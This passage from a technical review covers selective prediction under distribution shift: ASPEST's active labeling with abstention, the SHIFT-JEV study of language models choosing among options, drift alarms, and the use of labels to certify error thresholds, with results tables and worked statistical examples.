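- **CINIC-10:** from CIFAR-10 images to a set with the same ten classes that also includes reduced ImageNet images.
- **Satellite images:** from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018, with 62 types of building or land use.
- **Amazon reviews:** new reviewers, with one to five stars to predict.
- **DomainNet:** three shifts from photos of 345 kinds of object to clip art, paintings and sketches.
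- **Otto:** a table of products in nine categories, with statistical outliers as the target domain.

The next table shows coverage with 500 labels. The "no labels" and "random labels" columns use an ensemble of five models. "Best alternative" is the highest result among 14 combinations, each pairing a single model or an ensemble with a sampling method. The last column compares ASPEST with the ensemble without target labels and equals the reduction in the number of inputs that people handle.

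| Target domain | Required accuracy | No labels | Random labels | Best alternative | ASPEST | Extra inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 90% | 56.6% | 58.1% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 820 |
| Satellite images | 70% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 47.4% | 53.1% | 3,150 |
| Amazon reviews | 80% | 35.8% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 38.4% | 400 |
| Clip art | 80% | 26.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 37.4% | 1,450 |
| Paintings | 70% | 22.4% | 25.4% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 1,440 |
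| Sketches | 70% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 17.9% | 1,580 |
| Otto | 80% | 67.7% | 70.7% | 75.9% | 77.9% | 870 |

ASPEST had the highest coverage on all seven shifts. Its average lead was 3.1 points over the best alternative on each shift and 4.9 points over labeling randomly chosen examples. The first comparison is strict because an engineer would not know in advance which alternative would do best. ASPEST's average lead over one fixed alternative, the ensemble with margin sampling, was 4.0 points.

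On the Amazon reviews, labels were hardly worth collecting. The ensemble without target labels had higher coverage than any of the 14 alternatives with 500 labels. ASPEST reduced the number of reviews that people handle by only about 400 out of 22,500. Even this reduction is uncertain, because coverage without labels had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, or about 430 reviews, across three runs.

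Labels raised coverage by improving accuracy and probably by improving ranking as well. With 1,000 labels, ASPEST was 52.4% accurate on the satellite images, compared with 41.1% for the unlabeled ensemble. This raised the maximum possible coverage from 58.7% to 74.9%, while actual coverage rose from 37.6% to 59.9%. On the Amazon reviews, the maximum rose only from 79.9% to 81.8%, and actual coverage rose from 35.8% to 41.0%. Coverage can rise faster than its maximum even if AUROC stays the same, so these figures alone do not show how much the ranking improved.

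Rabanser and Papernot point out that a higher AUROC does not always mean a higher AUACC. AUACC averages accuracy over coverage levels, including some that an operator may never use. On clip art, ASPEST's lead over the best alternative was 2.8 points in AUACC but 5.2 points in coverage at 80% accuracy.

### Which parts of the method matter

Chen and colleagues removed the two main components in turn. The table shows AUACC.

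| Version | SVHN, 100 labels | SVHN, 500 labels | Clip art, 500 labels | Clip art, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, smallest margins | 78.6 | 94.3 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| With checkpoint averaging only | 78.1 | 94.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
| With self-training only | 83.8 | 96.5 | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| ASPEST, with both | 88.8 | 96.6 | 71.6 | 73.3 |

On the house numbers, checkpoint averaging had no effect on its own but added 5 points to self-training when there were only 100 labels. On clip art, each component helped on its own. Averaging probably helps self-training by making the pseudo-labels less confident. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues found that a single model became more confident in its errors as it trained on 100 target labels. The final checkpoint was not always the best in accuracy or ranking.

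Self-training needs several rounds to have much effect. After one round with 100 labels, it raised AUROC by only 0.4 points on the house numbers and 0.5 on the Amazon reviews. The next table shows how AUACC on the house numbers depended on the number of rounds, with 100 labels in total.

| Rounds | Five models, smallest margins | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
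| 10 | 78.6 | 88.8 |
| 20 | 76.8 | 91.3 |

With a single round, ASPEST did worse than the simpler ensemble. In the first round it chooses images using a model that is wrong on three quarters of them, and its confident pseudo-labels are likely to be poor too. More rounds let it correct both the selection and the pseudo-labels, so the operator needs people who can label ten small batches, pausing for training between them. On clip art, where the source model starts out better, ASPEST already reached an AUACC of 69.4 after one round, compared with 71.6 after ten.

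Including source data in training helped most when labels were scarce. Without it, ASPEST's AUACC fell from 88.8 to 84.5 on the house numbers with 100 labels, and from 71.6 to 68.6 on clip art with 500. With 500 house-number labels, leaving out the source data slightly improved the result. Excluding inputs with a confidence of exactly 1 from self-training also helped more when labels were scarce, adding 1.9 points with 100 house-number labels and almost nothing with 500. Lowering the minimum confidence for pseudo-labels from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced AUACC by 4.9 points with 100 house-number labels, but by less than a point in the other settings.

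The results with 100 labels are noisy. ASPEST's AUACC was 84.9 with four models, 88.8 with five and 84.5 with six. There is no obvious reason for five models to be better than both four and six, so the headline figure of 88.8 may be a few points too high. The ensemble with margin sampling reached at most 80.3 with two to eight models, so ASPEST's advantage is larger than this noise.

### Adding unsupervised domain adaptation

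Unsupervised domain adaptation uses the target inputs without their labels. Chen and colleagues tried two such methods, DANN and CDAN, which match the network's representations of the source and target domains, as one kind of self-training ensemble does. The table shows coverage with 500 labels at the same required accuracies as before. The first column gives the best of 14 combinations, each made up of an ensemble, either DANN or CDAN, and a sampling method.

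| Target domain | Best ensemble with DANN or CDAN | ASPEST | ASPEST with DANN | ASPEST with CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 83.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 60.5% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Satellite images | 48.6% | 53.1% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 40.2% | 38.4% | 40.2% | 40.0% |
| Clip art | 36.2% | 37.4% | 37.4% | 36.6% |
| Paintings | 29.5% | 29.7% | 31.8% | 30.4% |
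| Sketches | 18.6% | 17.9% | 16.4% | 18.8% |
| Otto | 76.7% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.8% |

When the ensembles also train on the unlabeled target inputs, ASPEST loses most of its lead except on the house numbers and satellite images. The best ensemble matches or beats it on CINIC-10, the Amazon reviews and the sketches. So part of ASPEST's advantage in the earlier comparison, where the ensembles did not train on these inputs, may come from using them.

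Adding DANN or CDAN to ASPEST can raise or lower its coverage. With 1,000 labels, DANN raised coverage on the sketches from 20.4% to 23.2%. With 100 labels, DANN lowered coverage on the house numbers from 52.1% to 37.9%, and CDAN lowered it to 31.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the representations of the two domains failed to align in such cases. An operator who has used the whole labeling budget for training has no labels left to detect such a drop.

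### From best thresholds to deployment

All of these coverage figures are for the best threshold. An operator cannot use the labels that ASPEST collects to certify a threshold, because they are not a random sample and the models train on them, so the operator would have to find one another way.

A separate random sample can certify a threshold, but it could require nearly as many labels as training. Suppose the error target is 20%, and 15% of the sampled answers are wrong at a somewhat stricter threshold. Showing with 90% confidence that the true error is at most 20% takes about 130 answered inputs. If the system answers a third of the pool, people have to label about 390 random inputs. On the Amazon reviews, certifying the threshold would use up almost all of the 400 reviews saved.

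ASPEST also needs the whole pool in advance. It only has to store the average probabilities for each pool input, not the checkpoints. To answer new inputs later, an operator would have to save the checkpoints or repeat the procedure for each new batch. Chen and colleagues leave streams of inputs to future work. With 500 labels, a run took from 18 minutes to almost three hours on the researchers' hardware, excluding labeling time.

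The experiments used small models that are now old, including a network with four convolutional layers for the digits and a ResNet-50 for DomainNet, with images reduced to 96 by 96 pixels. For the reviews, they trained a small network on the output of RoBERTa, an early language model whose weights stayed fixed. A stronger model would probably start with higher accuracy, so labels would improve it less, and the gains might be closer to those on CINIC-10 than those on the house numbers.

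Chen and colleagues set four of ASPEST's parameters on a labeled DomainNet shift, from photos to infographics, and used the same values everywhere else. This avoids tuning on each test set, but may slightly favor ASPEST on the other three DomainNet shifts.

### Theories of active learning with abstention

The link between active learning and selective prediction is older than ASPEST. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 study of classifiers that answer only when they are certain to be right. The best strategy keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far and answers only where all of them agree. CAL, an active learning algorithm, requests labels only where those classifiers disagree, so the same region of disagreement determines both when to abstain and what to label.

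Abstention can also reduce the number of labels that learning requires. Suppose the label of some input is "yes" with a probability of either 51% or 49%. Determining which takes on the order of 10,000 labels, and halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of labels needed. A system that may abstain on that input can skip this step. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, proved that abstention can make the number of labels grow far more slowly as the permitted excess error ε shrinks, even when abstaining is penalized almost as much as a random guess.

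Their algorithm is impractical to run in general. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) gives an efficient one for two classes. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of ½ − γ. This algorithm keeps every probability function that fits the labels almost as well as the best one, and finds the range of probabilities they give for each input. The table shows what it does when γ is 0.1.

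| Possible probability of "yes" | Prediction | Buy a label? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.80 | "yes" | no |
| 0.45 to 0.58 | abstain | no |
| 0.35 to 0.70 | best current guess | yes |

The better answer is already clear in the first row. In the second, the whole range lies between 0.4 and 0.6, where abstaining is the best choice. Another label could change the decision only in the third row.

The number of labels needed grows as 1/γ² times a power of log(1/ε), instead of as 1/ε², so the method saves many labels only if ε is much smaller than γ. If γ is 0.01, 1/γ² alone is 10,000. The theory also assumes that one of the candidate functions gives the true probabilities or comes within ε of them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks.

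This kind of abstention does not produce a low selective error. With γ at 0.1, the system answers an input even when the answer is known to have only a 61% chance of being right. It abstains only when the label is known to be close to 50/50. An operator with a 10% error target needs it to abstain whenever its confidence in the answer is too low.

Zhu and Nowak prove that selecting examples by uncertainty alone can waste the budget on those whose labels are as random as a coin toss. For any sufficiently large budget *B*, there is a problem on which every such method therefore has an expected excess error of at least order 1/*B*. Their algorithm can reach a much smaller error on the same problem.

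ASPEST's margin rule could waste labels on ambiguous examples, such as a review on the border between four and five stars, whose margin stays small however many labels the model has seen. This may partly explain why, on the Amazon reviews, an ensemble had higher coverage with random sampling (34.4%) than with margin sampling (33.4%).

Disagreement between models can separate ambiguous inputs from those the models haven't learned to classify. If five models all give two classes equal probability, they don't disagree, and another label will probably not help. If some give one class a high probability and the rest give the other a high probability, a label would show which models are wrong. The margin between the two classes in the averaged prediction can be small in both cases. Choosing inputs by disagreement was the best alternative to ASPEST on CINIC-10, clip art, paintings and Otto.

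*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) used a similar score, which measures how arbitrary a prediction is, to decide both when to abstain and which examples to label. Abstaining based on this score was close to optimal on one of three partly synthetic datasets and less effective on the other two.

### Later work on fixed pools and language models

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) uses the same setting of a fixed pool and a labeling budget, and returns to the older idea of answering only where all plausible classifiers agree. The method represents inputs as points and assumes a limit *L* on how quickly a class's lead over its strongest rival can change with distance.

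Suppose an image labeled "cat" has a lead of at least 2 for "cat" over every other class, and *L* is 4. At a distance of 0.3 from this image, the lead is still at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8, so every classifier that satisfies the assumptions predicts "cat". At a distance of 0.6, the limit no longer rules out the other classes, and the system abstains unless other labeled images rule them out. The method uses its labeling budget on inputs whose surrounding regions together contain as much of the pool as possible. Choosing these inputs one at a time covers at least 63% as much of the pool as the best possible selection.

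Khosravani reports useful coverage on pools of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images with few labels. The certificate guarantees that the permitted classifiers agree, but they can all be wrong. For example, if a domain shift moves huskies close to a labeled wolf, every permitted classifier may label them as wolves.

For language models, researchers have mainly used active learning to improve the model itself. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes its use in supervised fine-tuning and in collecting human preferences between answers, and adds a method that requests labels during reinforcement learning. Such labels could correct the wrong majority votes that mislead training on unlabeled questions, but only if the method selects the questions where the majority is wrong. When nine of ten samples give the same wrong answer, the margin between the two most common answers is at least 80 percentage points,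 so a rule that selects questions with small margins would leave that question unlabeled.

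## SHIFT-JEV: a labeled batch for language models that choose among options

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues studied language models that choose among listed options, first without labels from the new domain and then with a labeled batch from each new task. Unlike the ASPEST results, theirs come from thresholds fixed in advance using separate calibration data.

### Models and tests

Software that routes customer messages or sorts documents has to choose from a fixed list and needs a probability for each option. Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, returns these probabilities directly. Saeed and colleagues got the same output from ordinary open models. Their prompt numbers the options and begins the reply, so the model only has to write a number. They take the model's probability for each number, apply temperature scaling, and use the result as the probability of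 that option.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four source tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, and answering yes-or-no and science questions. They used a third model, Phi-4-mini, without fine-tuning. The table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the source tasks and ten shifted tests.

| Test | What is new | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tasks | nothing | 78.5% | 91.4% |
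| Banking77 | customer messages, 77 intents | 19.2% | 56.3% |
| Twitter-Fin | financial tweets, 20 topics | 38.2% | 59.5% |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 46.5% | 71.3% |
| News, imbalance ratio 10 | topic frequencies | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| News, imbalance ratio 100 | topic frequencies | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| CLINC150 | 15 intents, and half of the requests fit none | 71.5% | 86.2% |
| Reordered options | order of the list | 76.8% | 89.9% |
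| Reworded options | names of the options | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Extra option | a near-duplicate of another option | 69.3% | 89.1% |
| Correct option removed | no right answer | 0% | 0% |

### Coverage without target labels

Saeed and colleagues used a learned error score instead of the top probability alone. The score is a logistic regression that estimates the chance that the model's choice is wrong. Its basic version uses the entropy, the top probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities and the number of options. The calibration set combined the source tasks with two others, science questions and emotion labels, that stood in for future shifts. They fitted the score on half of this set and used the other half to certify a threshold for a 10% error target at 90% confidence.

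This certificate does not cover the shifted tests, so SHIFT-JEV reports how often the error exceeded 10% in practice. The counts below cover nine tests and three training runs. They exclude the one test that has no right answer. Coverage and error are averages. "Pooled" means that one threshold was set using the source and stand-in data together.

| Rule | Coverage, 0.6B | Error | Above target | Coverage, 4B | Error | Above target |
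|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, pooled | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, pooled | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Conformal sets with one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

The best possible selector would average about 71% coverage with the small model and 89% with the larger one. Actual coverage was very uneven. In simulated streams from one training run, the learned score accepted answers for about 90% of the news articles but for none of the Banking77 or Twitter-Fin examples. On MMLU, the small model answered 18.2% of the questions with an error of 27.3%, and the larger one answered 66.5% with an error of 16.0%. The average error is lower partly because a test with no answers counts as zero error.

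The learned score ranks errors within a test no better than the top probability does. With the small model, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.228 for the learned score and 0.229 for the top probability. With the larger model, the top probability was slightly better. The learned score's advantage is that a given value corresponds to a more similar chance of error across tasks, whereas a top probability of 0.6 corresponds to a different chance of error with two options than with 77.

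That advantage may not carry over to other models. With Phi-4-mini, the top probability stayed within the target in all nine tests, with 49.0% coverage, while the learned score exceeded the target in two of the nine, with 47.9% coverage. The 27 results for each Qwen model also provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would, because the three runs used the same test questions.

A 5% target often could not be met. When Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds on source data alone, the Qwen models abstained on every source input in five of six runs. In one of these five runs, the procedure stopped because the strictest threshold failed, although more permissive thresholds would have passed.

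### Routing by distance from the source data

The full version of SHIFT-JEV also uses unlabeled inputs to decide which threshold applies. It embeds each input's text and measures the distance to its nearest neighbors among the source inputs. An input farther away than 95% of source inputs counts as unknown and gets the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on source data and the other on the stand-in tasks.

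Routing hardly changed the results because the stand-in threshold was rarely the stricter one. With the small model, the full version answered 33.3% of shifted inputs and exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests. With the larger model, it answered 60.1% and exceeded the target in 6 of 27. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest failures, 3 with the small model and 2 with the larger one, at 32.8% and 52.7% coverage. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new shifts.

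Distance from the source data is a poor sign of error. Used alone, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for the small model and 0.50 for the larger one. The CLINC150 requests look unfamiliar but are fairly easy, while MMLU questions resemble the source questions, and the models often answer them confidently but wrongly. Kamath and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar questions failed for the same reason. Distance also cannot detect a change in the options, because the input text stays the same. When the correct option was missing, the full version still answered about 60% of the questions, all wrongly.

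### Alarms for a changed stream

A monitor can track a stream of inputs instead of judging each one. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 source inputs followed by 200 shifted ones. One of their alarms, CUSUM, adds up how far a signal rises above its usual level and goes off when the sum passes a limit. With distance or the error score as the signal, it detected the shift in 97% to 100% of the domain-shift and CLINC150 streams, after an average of 2 to 13 shifted inputs.

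A change in class frequencies is harder to notice. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. If the system makes more mistakes on complaints than on other messages, its selective error rises, as it did in the easy-and-hard example when hard questions became more common.

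Each complaint still looks like earlier complaints, so its embedding is no farther from the source data. If the model is equally confident on both kinds of message, average confidence doesn't change either. But the model now labels many more messages as complaints, and a chi-squared test on the predicted labels can detect this. The test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts for each class, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. With four equally common news topics, a window of 50 articles should contain about 12.5 of each. Counts of 35, 9, 4 and 2 give a total of 56, whereas chance alone would give a total above 7.8 only about 5% of the time.

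In the streams with new topic frequencies, alarms based on confidence or distance went off at most 1% of the time. The test on predicted labels detected the shift in 95% of these streams with the small model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 articles. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

An alarm can occur even when the error has not risen above its target. In these news streams, the average error was between 5.4% and 8.6% before the threshold changed. Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm lowered the small model's coverage by about 11 points, with little benefit. The switch was more useful on MMLU, where the share of streams with an error above 10% fell from 98% to 44% with the small model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On CLINC150, the switch lowered the small model's coverage from 14% to 5%, and the remaining answers were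 no safer.

If only the class frequencies have changed, an engineer can also correct the probabilities without labels. The engineer multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, re-estimates the new shares from the corrected probabilities, and repeats. The old shares are unknown for a model without training data for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues used the model's average prediction on earlier inputs. This lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 points on the two of five datasets where the error was highest. Recalibration on labeled data lowered the error much further.

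### Adapting to a labeled batch

Saeed and colleagues then gave the Qwen models labeled batches from Banking77, an unshifted control set, Twitter-Fin and CLINC150, in that order. Each batch had 300 training items and 260 held-out items. They used 80 of the held-out items to test whether the update helped, 20 to check later updates for forgetting, and 160 to certify a new threshold. Training also included stored examples from earlier tasks.

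The system keeps an update only if the updated model beats the current one in a sign test on the 80 items and lowers accuracy on earlier tasks by at most 5 points. The sign test ignores items where both models are right or both are wrong. If the updated model wins 12 of the other items and loses 5, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is 7%, which is below the 10% limit. With 11 wins and 6 losses, the probability is 17% and the system rejects the update, even though accuracy on the 80 items rose by 6 points.

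The sign test correctly rejected every update on the control set. It accepted all of the small model's remaining updates, but it rejected the larger model's Twitter-Fin update in all three runs because the gains, 2.5 to 7.5 points, were too small to confirm with 80 items. In average accuracy, the larger model was 0.4 to 1.4 points behind five simpler training methods, while the small model was 2.4 to 4.2 points ahead of them. Most of the small model's advantage came from the stored examples and other parts of the training recipe, not from the sign test.

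The next table, from a single training run, shows accuracy after all four batches, and coverage and error at a 10% target. The adapted models answered nothing on any of the three tasks when thresholds were certified on the source and stand-in data.

| Task and model | Accuracy | Coverage with new thresholds | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 0.6B | 89.0% | 44.5% | 4.5% |
| CLINC150, 4B | 96.3% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
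| Banking77, 0.6B | 56.0% | 0% | no answers |
| Banking77, 4B | 68.0% | 0% | no answers |
| Twitter-Fin, 0.6B | 60.2% | 1.2% | 40.0% |
| Twitter-Fin, 4B | 69.7% | 7.3% | 27.3% |

On CLINC150, the larger model could have answered every request and still met the target, but the old thresholds rejected them all. Each request has 16 options, more than any calibration task has, so the error score probably overestimated the risk. Even with the new threshold, the model left a third of the requests unanswered. Part of this loss may come from routing, because the system assigns some requests to other tasks or to none, and the thresholds applied to those requests are too strict for CLINC150.

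On Banking77, the small model's accuracy rose from about 19% to 55% over three runs, and the larger model's from 56% to 69%, but no threshold could be certified for either. Before the update, even the small model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong at least 30% of the time. Confident errors may have remained after the update, but 160 labels are also too few to reliably certify a modestly successful threshold. For example, if a model answered 20% of the messages at some threshold, with an error rate of 5%, it would answer about 32 of the 160 labeled messages. Certification would require all 32 answers to be right, which would happen only 19% of the time.

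The Twitter-Fin figures are based on very few answers. The small model answered 5 of 400 tweets and got 2 wrong, and the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. Saeed and colleagues conclude that certification on 160 items is fragile. But a threshold with either answer rate could hardly have been certified on Twitter-Fin, because certification requires at least 22 answered items and 160 tweets would yield only about 2 or 12. More likely, the system mistook some tweets for CLINC150 requests and applied that task's more permissive threshold, whose certificate does not cover tweets.

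Updating a model can also invalidate the thresholds set for earlier tasks. *SHIFT-JEV* sets a new source threshold after the last batch, but the small model's error on source data was still 11.6%. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks and tracked how often their prediction sets contained the right answer. On one task, this rate fell from 87% to 34% after one update on unrelated data, while accuracy changed by two points. Recalibrating with 1,000 new labels per task kept the average drop to about one point.

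### Dividing labels between training and certification

More training labels help more on some tasks than on others. On Banking77, a single update with 75 labels did not pass the sign test. With 150 labels, the small model's accuracy rose from 18% to 40%, and another 150 added only 7 points. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels DeBERTa, a conventional classifier, needs to become more accurate than Jev, which uses none. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels for hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 for one set of user intents. On CLINC150, it was never clearly more accurate than Jev.

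Better training can also reduce the number of labels needed for certification. Suppose a threshold has a true error of 5% and the target is 10%. An engineer who tests only this threshold needs about 128 answered examples for an 80% chance of certifying it at 90% confidence. If training lowers the true error to 2%, 52 examples give a 91% chance.

The engineer can save more labels by leaving out inputs the system would abstain on. Confidence scores are available before labeling, so the engineer can label a random sample of only the inputs that the most permissive candidate threshold would accept. If the system answers half of its inputs at that threshold, this halves the number of labels needed to test it. Stricter thresholds would still accept only part of the sample.

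It makes sense to compare the model's accuracy with the required coverage before training. The larger Qwen model was right on 86% of CLINC150 requests before any update, so the best possible selector could have answered 96% of them at a 10% error rate. A new threshold alone might have been enough. On Banking77, the small model's maximum coverage was 21%, and only a better model could raise it.

In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) found that the usual equal split between training and calibration data does not generally give the shortest prediction intervals. In linear regression, the two sets should grow at the same rate. For a kernel method with four features, the training set should grow 100-fold when the calibration set grows 10-fold. Models that learn slowly therefore need a larger share of the labels for training. The theory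 covers numerical predictions and its formulas leave out constants, so an engineer cannot use it to decide how to divide 560 labels for a selective predictor.

Training labels can also be used to train an error predictor instead of the main model. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the target labels to train a small classifier that predicts whether the main model is right, and the rest to calibrate prediction sets. With 200 to 2,000 labels on Camelyon17 tissue slides, this gave smaller sets than retraining the main model. The sets were appropriately larger on inputs where the main model was unreliable.

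Kamath and colleagues found the opposite for question answering, where 2,000 target labels helped more when used to train BERT than when used to train its calibrator. The size of the shift may explain the difference. In the Camelyon17 test, 90% of the target slides came from the original hospital, so the existing model already suited most of them. BERT, by contrast, answered most questions in the new datasets incorrectly.

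### Guarantees for each class

A certificate for the overall error rate can hide a class on which the model usually fails. In an example from *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, by Han, Qu and colleagues, an image classifier trained on clip art returns sets of labels for photographs. The sets contained the right class for 98.1% of all photographs, but for only 19.2% of those in the worst class.

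Protecting every class takes many more labels. To allow a miss rate of at most α in each of *K* classes, with a total failure probability of δ, their method needs at least *m* labels per class, where

(1 − α)^*m* ≤ δ/(2*K*)

With 60 classes, α = 10% and δ = 5%, *m* is 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer than *m* labels, the method has to include it in every set. Banking77's 77 classes would need 70 labels each at δ = 10%, or 5,390 in total, while a batch of 160 has about two per class. These counts give valid sets, but the sets can be very large. In the 60-class test with 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those calibrated without the joint guarantee. Halving the permitted error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels.

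Rare classes require more labeling when labels come from a random stream. A class that makes up 1% of inputs takes about 7,400 labels to yield 74 examples. In a simulation with 345 classes, some ten times as common as others, the researchers drew enough labels to give every class its minimum if the classes had been equally common. On average, 59% of the classes still had too few. An operator with a small budget may therefore have to settle for an overall guarantee, or protect only the few classes where errors do the most harm.

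### Estimating selective error with fewer labels

Active testing chooses which inputs to label in order to measure a model's error, rather than to improve the model as ASPEST does. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) defines the task as labeling part of a fixed pool to get an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole pool. If the pool contains only the inputs that the system answers, this error is the selective error.

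Neyman allocation divides the pool into groups and takes more labels from groups that are large or have more variable errors. Suppose one group holds 80% of the answers and has an error rate of 2%, while the other holds 20% and has an error rate of 30%, so the selective error is 7.6%. Estimating it from 100 random labels gives a standard error of 2.7 points. Taking 55 labels from the safer group and 45 from the riskier one, and weighting each group by its share of the pool, reduces the standard error to 2.0 points, which would take about 170 random labels to match.

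The engineer has to guess each group's error rate in advance, often using a second model, but a bad guess makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that helper models that need little compute are good enough, and gives a way to estimate during testing how precise the estimate is. To certify a threshold with these labels, an engineer would need a confidence bound designed for weighted samples.

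Prediction-powered inference instead combines a small random sample of labels with a second model's judgments of many unlabeled answers:

estimated selective error = share of unlabeled answers judged wrong + share of labeled answers that are wrong − share of labeled answers judged wrong

Suppose a judge model marks 12% of 2,000 unlabeled answers as wrong. It also marks 11 of 100 labeled answers as wrong, but only 8 of the 100 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 12% + 8% − 11% = 9%. The last two terms correct the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average even with a poor judge, if both samples come from the target domain.

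The judge adds more precision when it makes fewer mistakes. If it misjudges 5 of the 100 labeled answers, the standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 from the labels alone, so 100 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 135 without it. If it misjudges 10, the estimate is less precise than one made without the judge. When selective error is low, the judge therefore improves the estimate only if it makes fewer mistakes than the system it is judging. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the judge's part an adjustable weight. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone.

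*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, turns such estimates into certificates. They tested prediction sets on ImageNet, with the classifier's own top answers as substitute labels. With 130 labels, a bound based on the normal approximation was too optimistic, and the sets missed their target in 18% of trials instead of the permitted 10%. An exact version for right-or-wrong losses worked better than using labels alone when labels were scarce.

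That exact version is less suited to selective error. It adds a bound on the share of answers judged wrong to a bound on the errors that the judge misses, but does not subtract the right answers that the judge marks as wrong. In the example, it could not certify a 10% target because the judge marks 12% of the answers as wrong, although the estimated error is 9%. The system's own answers cannot replace the judge, because they would always match themselves and the unlabeled inputs would add no information about the error.
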